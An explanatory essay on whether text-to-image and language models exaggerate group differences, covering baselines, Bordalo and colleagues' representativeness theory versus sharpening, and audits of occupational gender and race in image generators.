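# Do generative models exaggerate group differences beyond their training data?

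## What it means for a model to exaggerate a group

Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Seshadri, Singh and Elazar used it to draw engineers. About 10% of the engineers it drew were women, compared with 25% in the pictures of engineers it was trained on.

Programs of this kind are generative models. They produce new images or text in response to a written request, called the prompt. Chatbots, for example, are generative models for text. Much of what these models produce portrays members of groups, such as an engineer in a stock photograph, a nurse in a short story, or a blind voter in a simulated opinion poll. A model exaggerates when the groups in its output differ more from one another than they do in some baseline. The engineers appear to meet this definition when the baseline is 25%, but other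 baselines are possible. People also use the word "exaggeration" for several faults other than a share that is too low.

### Each output is a draw

Many different pictures could satisfy a request for a picture of a dog, though some fit better than others. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, starts from this fact and uses probability to express how well each picture fits. The model learns a probability distribution over possible pictures, given the prompt, from a finite collection of examples. It then generates a picture by drawing one at random from that distribution. A language model does much the same with text. It assigns a probability to every word that might come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats, so a finished paragraph is also a single draw from a distribution over possible paragraphs.

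A single picture of a male engineer is therefore no evidence that a model exaggerates. Suppose a model has learned to show women in a quarter of its pictures of engineers. A set of ten such pictures will include no women about one time in eighteen, since 0.75 to the tenth power is 0.056. Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each occupation and each wording of the prompt. In a set of that size, the expected number of women is 125, and chance alone would rarely push the count below 105. A count of 50 would mean that the model's underlying share of women is below one in four.

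Audits of language models need large samples for the same reason. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 fictional worker profiles per occupation from three of the four models they tested, and 1,000 from the fourth. They sent each request separately because a model that writes ten engineers in one reply can balance the list. Unlike a picture, a sentence can also state a group's share directly, as in "most Floridians are retired", so a single sentence can be enough to show an error.

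### Base rates, diagnostic traits and reference groups

Florida is a useful example because the stereotype that its residents are old is well known. The U.S. Census Bureau estimates that people aged 65 and over made up 22.8% of the state's population in July 2025, compared with 18.9% of the U.S. population as a whole. The share of a group that has a trait is called the trait's base rate, so the base rate of old age in Florida is 22.8%. A trait is diagnostic of a group if it is more common there than in the reference group, the people the group is compared with. Old age is therefore a diagnostic trait of Floridians when the reference group is the U.S. population.

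A trait can be diagnostic of a group even if most of its members lack it. Being 65 or over is diagnostic of Floridians, yet more than three quarters of them are younger. Finishing high school is common in Florida but barely diagnostic. Among adults aged 25 and over, 89.9% have done so, compared with 89.6% nationally, so knowing that someone has a diploma is almost no help in predicting whether they live in Florida.

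The economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) use the same example in *Stereotypes*, citing the 2010 census, in which only about 17% of Floridians were elderly. They also cite the Irish, about 10% of whom have red hair. They argue that people overestimate both shares because the traits are distinctive. They also stress that a stereotype depends on the comparison group. If the same Floridians were compared with an imaginary retirement town where 60% of residents are over 65, their diagnostic trait would be youth.

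Base rates also don't capture within-group spread, which is how much members of the same group differ from one another. Florida has infants, students and ninety-year-olds, and a portrayal can lose that variety even when it gets the average age right.

### Three baselines

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image generator exaggerates how often librarians wear glasses, with firefighters as the reference group. The numbers below are invented.

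| Share wearing glasses | Librarians | Firefighters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Training images | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| What people believe | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Model's output | 65% | 35% | 30 points |

The model triples the real gap, but it exactly matches the gap in its training images, so the exaggeration was already in the data. Its gap is also half the one people imagine, so a casual user might think its images of librarians understate the difference. A second model that drew 80% and 20% would exaggerate relative to both the world and its own training data, and most users would notice nothing odd.

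Comparing a model's pictures with the real population shows how misleading they are. Comparing them with the training data isolates what the model added, and researchers call an imbalance that the model enlarges bias amplification. Seshadri and colleagues explain that a real-world baseline tests the data and the model together, whereas their baseline, the training data, tests whether the model reflects the data. Comparing the output with people's beliefs shows whether it resembles what people already think, which matters to anyone who suspects that models stereotype as people do.

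The baselines do differ in practice. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) found that the growth of images online makes gender bias considerably worse, so a model that copied the web faithfully could still misrepresent the world. Beliefs do not always show the widest gap, although they do in the table. Bordalo and colleagues found that Americans overstate the average differences between Republicans and Democrats, but the research they review on race and gender is mixed, with many studies reporting roughly accurate beliefs.

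Each baseline also requires a choice. For the real population, researchers must choose a country and a set of categories. Van der Linden and colleagues used only two genders and four racial or ethnic groups because American labour statistics had no finer categories. For the training data, researchers must decide which pictures count. The 25% for engineers falls to 10% when only pictures whose captions contain no gender word are counted, and Stable Diffusion did not exaggerate relative to that narrower baseline. For beliefs, researchers must decide whose beliefs to use. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared model answers separately with what members of a group wrote about themselves and with what outsiders wrote when imitating members.

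### Four ways to get a group wrong

Even with the baseline fixed, a portrayal can misstate how common a trait is in a group, overstate the gap between groups, make a group's members look too much alike, or show a difference where none exists.

The simplest error a model can make is to get a share wrong. In the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected, averaged over occupations and models, the share of Hispanic workers was 17 percentage points higher than in the labour statistics and the share of Asian workers was 12 points higher, while the share of White workers was 31 points lower and that of Black workers was 9 points lower. This kind of error does not necessarily change the differences between groups. If a generator raised the share of people wearing glasses by 10 percentage points among both librarians and firefighters, both shares would be wrong, but the difference between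 them would still be correct.

Exaggeration properly concerns the gap between two groups, which a model can get wrong even when its share for one of them is nearly right. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compares 100 images per post from each of three generators with the people who hold those posts in American hospitals. Men are 73.2% of the real chief executives and 9.4% of the real chief nursing officers, a gap of about 64 points. In Midjourney's images the shares are 96% and 7%, a gap of 89 points. In Google's Imagen they are 68% and 38%. Imagen's share for chief executives does not differ significantly from the real one, but its gap is only 30 points, and a gap smaller than the baseline's is flattening, the opposite of exaggeration.

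OpenAI's DALL-E is harder to classify. It drew men as 100% of chief executives and 46% of chief nursing officers. That gap is 54 percentage points, which counts as flattening. But because DALL-E drew no women as chief executives, the gap is infinite when measured in odds (men per woman). When a share is near 0% or 100%, the choice of unit can reverse the classification.

With many groups, one can separate the two faults by fitting a curve. Van der Linden and colleagues plotted each occupation's share in the model's output against its share in the labour statistics and fitted a curve through the 41 occupations. The height of the curve at the typical occupation measures the general shift, and its steepness measures whether the differences between occupations have grown or shrunk. For Asian workers the curve was much too steep. For Black workers it was too shallow, but the models showed almost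 no Black workers in the typical occupation, so the shallow slope reflects how little their share could vary rather than moderation.

Making the members of a group too alike is a separate fault. In the same audit, two of the models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, gave every profile in the typical occupation the same gender. The audit measured variety by entropy, which for gender is 0 when everyone falls into one category and 1 when the two are equal. The real workforce averaged 0.66, and the four models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. The loss of variety did not always follow the stereotype. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most chefs women, and one made every chef a woman.

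For a trait with only two values, the share of a group with each value determines the spread, so a group that is 100% male has no variety. For traits such as age, income or opinion, the average and the spread can vary independently. For example, if two groups have average ages of 45 and 50, and the ages in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years, the curves overlap by about 87% and a person's age is a poor clue to their group. If a model keeps both averages but cuts the standard deviation to one year, the overlap falls to about 1%. Anyone could then sort the members into groups by age, and the groups will seem far more different to a reader than they are, even though the gap between the averages hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues call this loss of variety within a group flattening, but the term can mean different things in different papers. Too little spread combined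 with exaggerated gaps between groups produces a caricature.

A model can also invent differences. Wang and colleagues asked the June 2023 version of GPT-4 for its thoughts on immigration as a person with impaired vision, and the answer mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Exaggeration enlarges a difference that exists, whereas here the model seems to have built a political outlook from the one fact it had about the person. Whether a difference counts as invented still depends on the baseline. In 27 of 48 comparisons across four models on opinion questions of this type, the answers for a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to the accounts of people with impaired vision. A difference that doesn't exist in the group may therefore still match what other people imagine about it.

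### Accuracy and what a model ought to produce

Comparing a model with any of these baselines describes its output but doesn't settle what it should draw or write. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that labour statistics reflect past injustice in the labour market, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would reproduce that injustice too. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that merely preserving a bias in the training data may be undesirable. Departing from a baseline isn't always harmful, either. Women made up 85% of the software developers that Google's Gemini 2.5 generated, against 20% of those in the American workforce. Some readers would welcome that in a careers brochure, but it would be a serious error in a dataset meant to simulate the workforce.

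## The representativeness theory, and how to tell it from sharpening

The representativeness theory of how people misjudge groups is precise enough to test against a model's output. According to the theory, people overstate the traits that set a group apart from another group, even when those traits are rare. Sharpening is a simpler explanation, in which people or models overstate whatever is already common. The two often lead to the same predictions, so results that seem to support one can easily be due to the other.

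### From resemblance to diagnosis

The theory goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972), they argued that people often predict by choosing the outcome that best represents their impression of a case, with little regard for how probable that outcome was to begin with. They called this shortcut representativeness. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most of their subjects thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

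An outcome can be representative because it is common, as a warm, sunny day is of summer. But Tversky and Kahneman also count a trait as representative of a class when it is "very diagnostic", meaning much more frequent in that class than in a reference class. They asked 105 people which is more representative of a Hollywood actress, to have divorced more than four times or to vote Democratic, and 65% chose the divorces. They then asked 102 other people which kind of actress is more common, and 83% chose the Democratic voters.

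So people found multiple divorce the more telling trait but still knew it was rarer. If distinctive traits made people overlook common ones, the second group would not have judged multiple divorce to be rarer. Distinctiveness must therefore raise people's estimate of how common a trait is without replacing that estimate.

### The weighting formula

The economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer expressed this idea as a ratio in 2010, in a model of how people judge hypotheses. In the 2016 paper *Stereotypes*, Bordalo and colleagues, a team that includes both of them, applied the ratio to beliefs about groups. They divide a group into types, which are mutually exclusive values of a trait, such as age brackets or occupations. Write p(t) for the share of type t in the group and q(t) for its share in the reference group. The representativeness of the type is the likelihood ratio:

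R(t) = p(t) / q(t)

The model assumes that a person has the true shares in memory but recalls representative types more easily. Each share therefore enters the person's belief with a weight, h(t):

belief(t) = p(t) × h(t) / [sum over all types s of p(s) × h(s)]

A type's weight rises or stays level as its own ratio rises, and falls or stays level as other types' ratios rise. Dividing by the sum makes the believed shares add up to 100%. If every type has a ratio of 1, all the weights are equal and the belief is correct.

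The 2016 paper leaves h open and offers several versions. In one, which Gennaioli and Shleifer had used in 2010, people recall only the few most representative types and give the rest no probability at all. Bordalo and colleagues also used this version in a 2014 draft. In another, people discount a type by a constant factor for each step down the ranking. Representativeness weighting is the version with an exponent:

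h(t) = [p(t) / q(t)]^θ

When θ is 0, the belief matches the truth, and the distortion grows as θ rises. Bordalo and colleagues introduce this version, with θ as an exponent, as "one convenient formulation", and most of their results hold without it. *Seeing What Is Representative* (Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, 2023) restates the model using only the version with the exponent.

For a trait that a person either has or lacks, the formula is simpler in odds, the number of people with the trait for each person without it:

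believed odds = odds in group × (odds in group / odds in reference group)^θ

This reproduces both answers about actresses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of actresses and 0.5% of other women have divorced more than four times, and that 60% of actresses and 50% of other women vote Democratic. With θ set to 1, people would believe that 36% of actresses have divorced that often and that 69% vote Democratic. Their estimate for divorce is about seven times the true figure, but they still believe that more actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often.

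### What the theory predicts

Suppose the likelihood ratio rises steadily along a scale such as income, so that the higher the income, the more typical it is of one group than of the other. People then give too much weight to the top of the scale for that group and to the bottom for the other. They correctly judge which group has the higher average but overestimate the gap. Psychologists call this a "kernel of truth" because the stereotype begins with a real difference.

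For two bell curves with the same spread, representativeness weighting moves each group's average away from the other's by θ times the gap between them. If two groups have average ages of 45 and 50 and θ is 1, people will believe the averages are 40 and 55. The gap triples, but the spread within each group stays the same.

Bordalo and colleagues apply this to a common belief about mathematics. In 2013, men averaged 531 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, and women averaged 499. The distributions were very similar, but men were twice as likely to get a perfect score. Someone who treats top scorers as representative of men will overestimate the difference between the averages.

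Under the theory, people can also exaggerate how varied a group is. If two groups have the same average but one has more people at both extremes, those extremes are representative of that group, and people will overstate its spread. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, people may see immigrants to the United States as either unskilled or very skilled.

Another prediction is that stereotypes are especially inaccurate when groups are similar. Similar here means that the types come in the same order of frequency in both groups, so both have the same most common type. It doesn't mean nearly identical, because two identical groups produce no distortion. A type's ratio for one group is the inverse of its ratio for the other, so the type most representative of one group is the least representative of the other. The shared most common type can therefore be the most representative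 of at most one group, so the stereotype of at least one group is built around a less common type.

A medical test shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 5% of people have a disease, and that the test detects 90% of cases but also flags 5% of healthy people. Most people are healthy both among those who test positive (51%) and among those who test negative (over 99%). But sickness is much more common among the positives, so with θ at 1, the believed share of sick people among them is 99%, while the true share is 49%. This is the neglect of prior probability that Kahneman and Tversky described, and here it follows from the formula. Stereotypes are more accurate when the most common type differs between the two groups. Most Swedes are blond and most Europeans are not, so the picture of a blond Swede is usually right.

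The size of the error also depends on the version of h. In the earlier Florida example, 22.8% of the state's residents are 65 or over, compared with 18.9% of all Americans. A person who recalled only the most representative type would believe that everyone in Florida is 65 or over. With representativeness weighting and θ at 1, the person would believe that only 27% are, and θ would have to be about 5 for that share to reach one half.

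Finally, because the formula includes q, the stereotype of a group can change with the comparison group, even if the group itself stays the same. Bordalo and colleagues point out that red hair distinguishes the Irish from other Europeans but not from the Scots. When the Irish are compared with the Scots, the more plausible stereotype is that they are Catholic.

### Experiments with shirts and surveys of voters

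To test this last prediction, Bordalo and colleagues showed people 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. After a few unrelated questions, participants estimated how many of each group wore each colour of T-shirt and earned rewards for accuracy. In both conditions, thirteen girls wore purple and twelve wore green. In the control condition, the boys wore the same mix. In the other condition, twelve boys wore blue instead of green, so only girls wore green and only boys wore blue.

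Among 301 participants, 35% of those in the control condition named the less common colour as the most common, compared with 46% in the other condition. Each group had one more purple shirt than green or blue. On average, control participants thought there were 0.54 more, and participants in the other condition thought there were 0.72 fewer.

The team ran six experiments of this kind with more than 1,000 people. In the four that used unordered types, such as colours, the effect averaged 9.3 percentage points and was in the predicted direction in five of six samples. In the two that used ordered types, the effect was also 9.3 points, but it was in the predicted direction in only three of five samples, and the pooled result was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.062).

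The T-shirt result supports the direction of the effect that the theory predicts, but the effect was smaller than representativeness weighting implies. No boy wore green, so the ratio for green was infinite, and any θ above 0 would lead people to believe that every girl wore green. Participants' estimate of the difference between the colours moved by only about one and a quarter shirts.

The evidence on real groups comes from two datasets on American politics. In one, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered 45 questions about morality, either for themselves or as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. In the other, from the American National Election Survey, more than 20,000 people between 1964 and 2012 placed themselves and the two main parties on ten issues, for a total of 66 combinations of issue and year. The believed gap between the two sides was larger than the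 real one in 109 of the 111 comparisons, by an average of 0.62 points across all comparisons on scales of six or seven points.

Many theories could explain this exaggeration, so Bordalo and colleagues also checked whether it was larger where the likelihood ratios predicted it would be. Conservatives' most common answer on whether it can ever be right to kill a human being was also their most representative one, and people misjudged the average conservative answer by only 0.09 positions. Conservatives' most representative answers on the moral relevance of caring for someone weak were far from their most common one, and the error was 1.06 positions. Across all the issues, people placed conservatives further to the right, and liberals further to the left, when the right-hand end of the scale was more representative of conservatives. The effect for liberals in the election surveys was only marginally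 significant.

The theory fits the data less closely in other respects. In its linear approximation, the believed average for a group equals the group's true average times some number above 1, minus the other group's true average times the excess over 1. The two coefficients should therefore add up to 1. For conservatives, they are 0.96 and −0.58 in the two datasets combined. The signs are right, but the sum is far too low, as it would be if respondents also tended to guess near the middle of the scale. The election surveys have a further weakness, because they compare beliefs about parties with the views of voters who call themselves liberal or conservative, and a party may really be more extreme than those voters. The morality questions avoid that problem, and respondents exaggerated slightly more on them.

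### Sharpening

Beliefs can become too extreme without any comparison between groups. A person or a program might simply lean towards whatever is common. Sharpening does this by raising each share to a power α greater than 1 and rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%:

sharpened(t) = p(t)^α / [sum over all types s of p(s)^α]

Lowering a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, sharpens its next-word probabilities in exactly this way.

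If the two groups with average ages of 45 and 50 each have a standard deviation of 15 years, sharpening with a power of 2 reduces it to 10.6 years without changing the averages. Representativeness weighting moves the averages apart but doesn't change the spread. Both processes would be needed to produce a caricature of groups like these.

Bordalo and colleagues used the political data to compare two models of recall. In the first, which closely resembles sharpening, people recall only the most likely positions, while in the second they recall only the most representative ones. The representativeness model fitted better, and it fitted best with recall limited to four or five positions on the scale. This is a moderate distortion, since people neglect only the least representative positions.

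### Three cases

The table applies representativeness weighting with θ at 1, and sharpening with α at 2, to three invented traits.

| Share in group | Share in reference group | After representativeness weighting | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 38% | 1% |
| 75% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 80% | 36% | 69% |

In the top row, the trait is five times as common in the group as in the reference group, so it gets a weight of 5. Lacking the trait gets a weight of 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. Multiplying the original shares by these weights gives 0.50 and 0.83, so the trait's share of the total becomes 38%. Sharpening squares the original shares to get 0.01 and 0.81, which makes the trait's share about 1%.

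Both methods give 90% in the middle row because the reference group splits evenly there. Its odds are 1 and drop out of the formula, leaving the group's own odds raised to the power 1 + θ. Representativeness weighting is then equivalent to sharpening with α = 1 + θ. The same holds for traits with more than two values if the reference group is spread evenly over them.

In the bottom row, most of the group has the trait, but it is even more common elsewhere. Representativeness weighting gives members with the trait a weight of 0.75 and those without it a weight of 2, which lowers the trait's share of the group to 36%. Sharpening instead raises that share to 69%.

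The exponents affect how far each share moves but not the direction. For a trait that people either have or lack, representativeness weighting raises the share if the trait is diagnostic of the group and lowers it if the trait is more common in the reference group. Sharpening raises any share above 50% and lowers any share below it. If most of the group has a trait and half of the reference group does, both accounts predict an increase, so the trait can't separate them. A rare diagnostic trait can, because representativeness weighting raises its share and sharpening lowers it. A majority trait that is even more common in the reference group also can, because representativeness weighting lowers its share and sharpening raises it.

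Measuring the reference group as well can distinguish the two theories in the uninformative case. An evenly split group stays at 50% under sharpening, but under representativeness weighting it falls to 25% when people compare it with the group at 75%.

A larger odds ratio between groups does not by itself show that a model favours distinctive traits, because sharpening can also produce one. Sharpening with a power of 2 squares the odds in both groups and therefore squares the ratio between them. In the top row, it reduces the shares to about 1.2% and 0.04%, which shrinks the gap from 8 percentage points to about 1 but raises the odds ratio from about 5 to about 30. The distinction between sharpening and representativeness matters for models because researchers have tested the representativeness theory on language models, and because image generators use a formula of the same form to make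 pictures fit a prompt.

### Rare traits and changing comparisons in human judgement

University students' beliefs about jobs are a real example of the top row. In *What Jobs Come to Mind*, Conlon and Patel (2023) asked 755 first-year students at Ohio State University what jobs Americans aged 30 to 50 do, given their degree subject. On average, the students overestimated the share of journalism or communications graduates who work as writers or journalists (actually about 4%) by 43 percentage points, the share of art graduates who are artists (17%) by 36 points, and the share of psychology graduates who are counsellors (21%) by 22 points.

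The survey gave students eleven outcomes, and with that many, sharpening always lowers a share of 4%, while representativeness weighting raises it. If the reference group is all graduates, about 0.7% of whom work as writers, a θ of 1 turns 4% into roughly 20%, and a θ of about 1.7 gives the students' 47%.

Conlon and Patel also checked whether students were just overrating common jobs, or jobs that come easily to mind whatever the subject. After accounting for both, they found that students still rated a subject's most distinctive job 29 points higher than other equally common jobs. Among the remaining jobs, students tended to overestimate the rare ones and underestimate the common ones, which is the reverse of sharpening.

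Nursing was an exception. Students underestimated how many nursing graduates become nurses, the subject's most distinctive job, largely because they thought 23% become doctors, when the true figure is 4%. Doctor is the second most distinctive job for nursing graduates, so students still overestimated a distinctive job, but not the one that would come first under the theory.

Conlon and Patel explain the pattern through memory. To judge how many biology graduates become doctors, students try to think of people who fit. Doctors come to mind easily because few of them studied anything else. Biology graduates who went into business are harder to recall, because they resemble the many business people who studied other subjects. On this explanation, memory produces much the same result as a likelihood ratio, without anyone calculating one.

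Esponda and colleagues tested the role of comparison directly. Participants estimated the scores of fictitious people from a green group, which averaged 40, and an orange group, which averaged 60. They knew each person's group and briefly saw a number of dots equal to that person's score. Their estimates were too high for orange people and too low for green ones, and the bias lasted through dozens of rounds. It disappeared when participants judged members of only one group throughout. Sharpening involves no reference group, so it can't explain why the bias disappeared without one.

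Participants could see the true distributions on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show that they held false beliefs about the groups. With practice, the bias disappeared when participants saw the dots before they learned the person's group. Esponda and colleagues conclude that the comparison changed how participants read the evidence about an individual, and they treat this as separate from stereotyping.

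### Whether stereotypes are inaccurate in the first place

The most direct challenge to the theory comes from research suggesting that stereotypes are mostly right, which would mean the theory explains an error that people seldom make. In *Unasked Questions*, Jussim (2018) accepts that some stereotypes are inaccurate but calls stereotype accuracy "one of the largest and most replicable effects" in social psychology. The *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2017), which summarises Jussim's 2012 book, grants that biases in how people see one another are real and occasionally powerful, but concludes that they are weak and short-lived on average.

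Part of the disagreement is about what accuracy means. Researchers often measure it as the correlation between beliefs and facts, which can't detect exaggeration. Someone who doubled every real difference between two groups would still have a perfect correlation. In the data on moral questions, the true positions of the two sides account for 83% of the variation in beliefs about conservatives and 92% in beliefs about liberals, yet those beliefs still overstate the gap. The theory also predicts accurate stereotypes wherever a group's most distinctive type is also its most common one.

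Underestimates are harder for the theory to explain. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that some studies of race and gender find people understating real differences, yet their model can only exaggerate a difference when the likelihood ratio rises steadily along a scale. They reply that other things also affect recall, including how often and how recently people have come across a type. That is plausible, but it limits the theory, because their main model doesn't predict when these influences will outweigh representativeness.

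The claim that biases are weak and short-lived also fits some settings better than others. Esponda and colleagues measured a bias that persisted through long practice. The students in Ohio were wrong by 43 points about a career some of them planned to pursue. Conlon and Patel found somewhat smaller errors of the same kind among adults they rewarded for accurate answers.

Jussim also accuses psychologists of a "processistic fallacy" in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a reply to critics on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. He says they demonstrate a mental process that could distort beliefs and then assume, without checking, that the beliefs are wrong. The studies of shirts, voters and careers avoid this mistake because they compare beliefs with known facts. The best-known examples in *Stereotypes*, the red-haired Irish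 and the elderly Floridians, do not avoid it, because Bordalo and colleagues report no survey of what people believe about either group.

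## What image generators show, compared with real populations

Image generators are easier to check against facts than human beliefs are, because a researcher can request hundreds of pictures of the same kind of worker and count who appears in them. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) reports an early count of this kind, called an audit. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 100 pictures of each occupation they studied, using the prompt "a photo of the face of" followed by the job, and compared the results with 2021 U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. By their labels, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% in the workforce, and every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was female.

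In American statistics, white people make up a larger share of cooks than of chefs, but the model drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. This reverses the real difference, so exaggeration of that difference can't explain it. Bianchi and colleagues point out that chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks and have more prestige, so the pictures fit a common stereotype linking white people with higher status better than they fit the workforce.

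### From prompt to comparison

Most later audits follow the same steps, each of which can distort the result. The researcher writes a prompt that doesn't specify the trait being studied, generates many pictures, labels the person in each one and compares the totals with official statistics.

Small changes in the wording of a prompt can reverse the gender skew in a model's images. Balestri (2026, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*) tested four phrases with nearly the same meaning on OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The model drew men in 99% of its pictures of "a human being" but in only 27.5% of those of "someone". An audit that used only one of these phrases would have missed the reversal.

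The number of pictures limits what an audit can detect. With 100 pictures per job, chance can move a share near one half by about 10 percentage points either way, the margin that *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports for its audit of 20 occupations. With 25 pictures, the margin is about 20 points. Merging the pictures hides the share. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) blended Stable Diffusion XL's pictures for each of 40 social roles into one composite face, and software classified only six of the 40 composites as women. But a composite could look male whether 60% or all of a role's pictures show men.

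To label the generated pictures, Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP, the component through which Stable Diffusion connects words with images. They gave CLIP photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, averaged its numerical descriptions for each group, and assigned each generated picture to the group with the closest average. The 99% figure therefore reflects CLIP's classifications, and human viewers might have classified some pictures differently. The method also forced every face into one of three racial categories.

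A generated face depicts no real person, so its only gender is the one a viewer perceives. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that labels based on perceived gender can still reveal disparities in aggregate. Workforce statistics, however, record the gender workers report for themselves, so even a perfect audit compares two slightly different measures.

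Errors in labelling gender can hide exaggeration or make it appear where there is none. If a labeller gets 4% of men and 4% of women wrong, it will label about 13% of pictures as women when the true share is 10%. Random errors like these pull extreme shares towards the middle and make a model look less extreme than it is. Errors that follow the stereotype have the opposite effect. Dong and Wang cite research in which background colours helped to predict gender even after researchers had removed the person from the picture. Similarly, a labeller that associated hard hats with men would overcount men in pictures of builders.

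Race labels are even less reliable. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label their pictures and checked 300 of them by hand. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The two human labellers scored 0.79 with each other and an average of 0.72 with Gemini. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was only 0.46.

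Balestri analysed the same pictures with two methods and got very different results. Face-analysis software classified 38 of the 1,600 people generated by GPT Image as Black, but skin-colour measurements placed only about four of the 1,600 in the darker half of a six-step scale. Most of the 38 must therefore have fallen in the lighter half. Lighting and make-up also affect these measurements. Women's skin measured darker than men's, and Balestri suggests that blush may explain part of the difference.

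Whether a generator appears to misrepresent a group depends partly on the population figures used for comparison. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compares its pictures of a "cleaner" with a workforce that is 46% female, but that figure averages janitors, who are about 29% female, with maids and housekeepers, who are about 89% female. A generator that drew only janitors, 29% of them female, would therefore appear to underrepresent women. Mucher and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew too many Asian people compared with the U.S. census, but its racial mix was closer to that of the world population.

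### Occupations in current generators

The widest recent comparison of image generators found that they strongly favour men and, to a lesser extent, exaggerate gender differences between jobs. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave 13 commercial generators 75 prompts, 25 each for typically male, typically female and neutral jobs. Each generator made one picture per prompt. An automated judge labelled whether each of the 965 pictures showed a man, and its labels matched a human rater's on 135 of 140 sampled pictures.

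Across all the jobs, the share of men in the pictures correlated strongly (0.87) with their share in American labour data. Pictures can still exaggerate differences when the correlation is high, and the averages show where they differ from the data. The last column gives the odds that a person in the pictures is a man, divided by the same odds for the workforce.

| Type of job | Men in U.S. workforce | Men in pictures | Difference | Odds of a man multiplied by |
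|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typically female | 17.0% | 22.5% | +5.5 points | 1.4 |
| Neutral | 49.8% | 68.3% | +18.5 points | 2.2 |
| Typically male | 81.1% | 93.0% | +11.9 points | 3.1 |

The table only partly supports Contreras's conclusion that the models amplify gender stereotypes. In typically female jobs, the models drew a slightly higher share of men than the workforce contains, which runs against the stereotype, but the difference was not statistically significant. Contreras's text describes it as a shortage of men, but the averages show an excess. The largest gap in percentage points was in neutral jobs, where there is little stereotype to amplify.

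A general bias toward drawing men would explain much of this. If a model doubled the odds of a man in every job, the three shares would be about 29%, 66% and 90%, close to what the generators produced. The rest is exaggeration, since the odds rise most where men are already the majority, and the gap between typically male and typically female jobs widens from 64 percentage points in the workforce to 70.5 in the pictures. The later section on guidance covers why male majorities grow more than female ones.

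The comparison data also have a weakness, since Contreras had four language models look up the share of men in each job and took the median of their answers. The excess of men in typically male jobs shrinks from 11.9 points to 8.5 when the images are compared with global figures gathered in the same way, but it remains significant.

Individual generators varied widely around the average. Runway's Gen-4 drew men in 96% of its pictures of typically male jobs and 4% of its pictures of typically female ones, a gap of 92 points. Ten of the 13 models had a wider gap than the workforce's 64 points, Google's Imagen 4 Fast matched it, and Amazon's two models had narrower gaps. One of them, Nova Canvas, drew men in 64% and 37.5% of its pictures respectively, a gap of 26.5 points. With about 25 pictures of each type, its true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 54 points, which is still below the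 workforce's.

The evidence is weaker for Titan, the other Amazon model, because it refused nine of the 25 prompts for typically male jobs. Most of its refusals involved authority figures, so the remaining images may not represent what it would have generated for the full set.

Audits with more pictures per job confirm the strongest male majorities. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, every model drew men in 97% to 100% of its pictures of programmers and 94% to 100% of its pictures of firefighters. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations. American statistics give the share of women for eight of those 11, and seven are mostly female. Midjourney therefore drew women mostly in stereotypically female jobs, and far too rarely overall.

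### The default person, and race by place and surname

When a prompt names no job, image generators can differ in the gender and age of the people they draw. Balestri collected 1,600 pictures from each of two models, GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, divided equally among four neutral phrases. Gemini drew women 94% of the time, while GPT Image drew men 71% of the time. The average apparent age was 26.5 years for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT Image. Software classified about 96% of the people from each model as white.

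Balestri did not compare these results with population figures, but about half of all people are women, so one model shows far too many women and the other far too few. The results show what a model fills in when the prompt gives no guidance. They don't count as exaggeration, because the prompts name no groups to compare.

Mucher and colleagues compared groups and found that differences between them often shrank. They requested pictures from Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell, 100 for each of 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, and compared the racial mix with U.S. census data. To match the census, about 31% of the pictures from Imagen and Flux, and 45% from Stable Diffusion, would have had to show someone of a different race.

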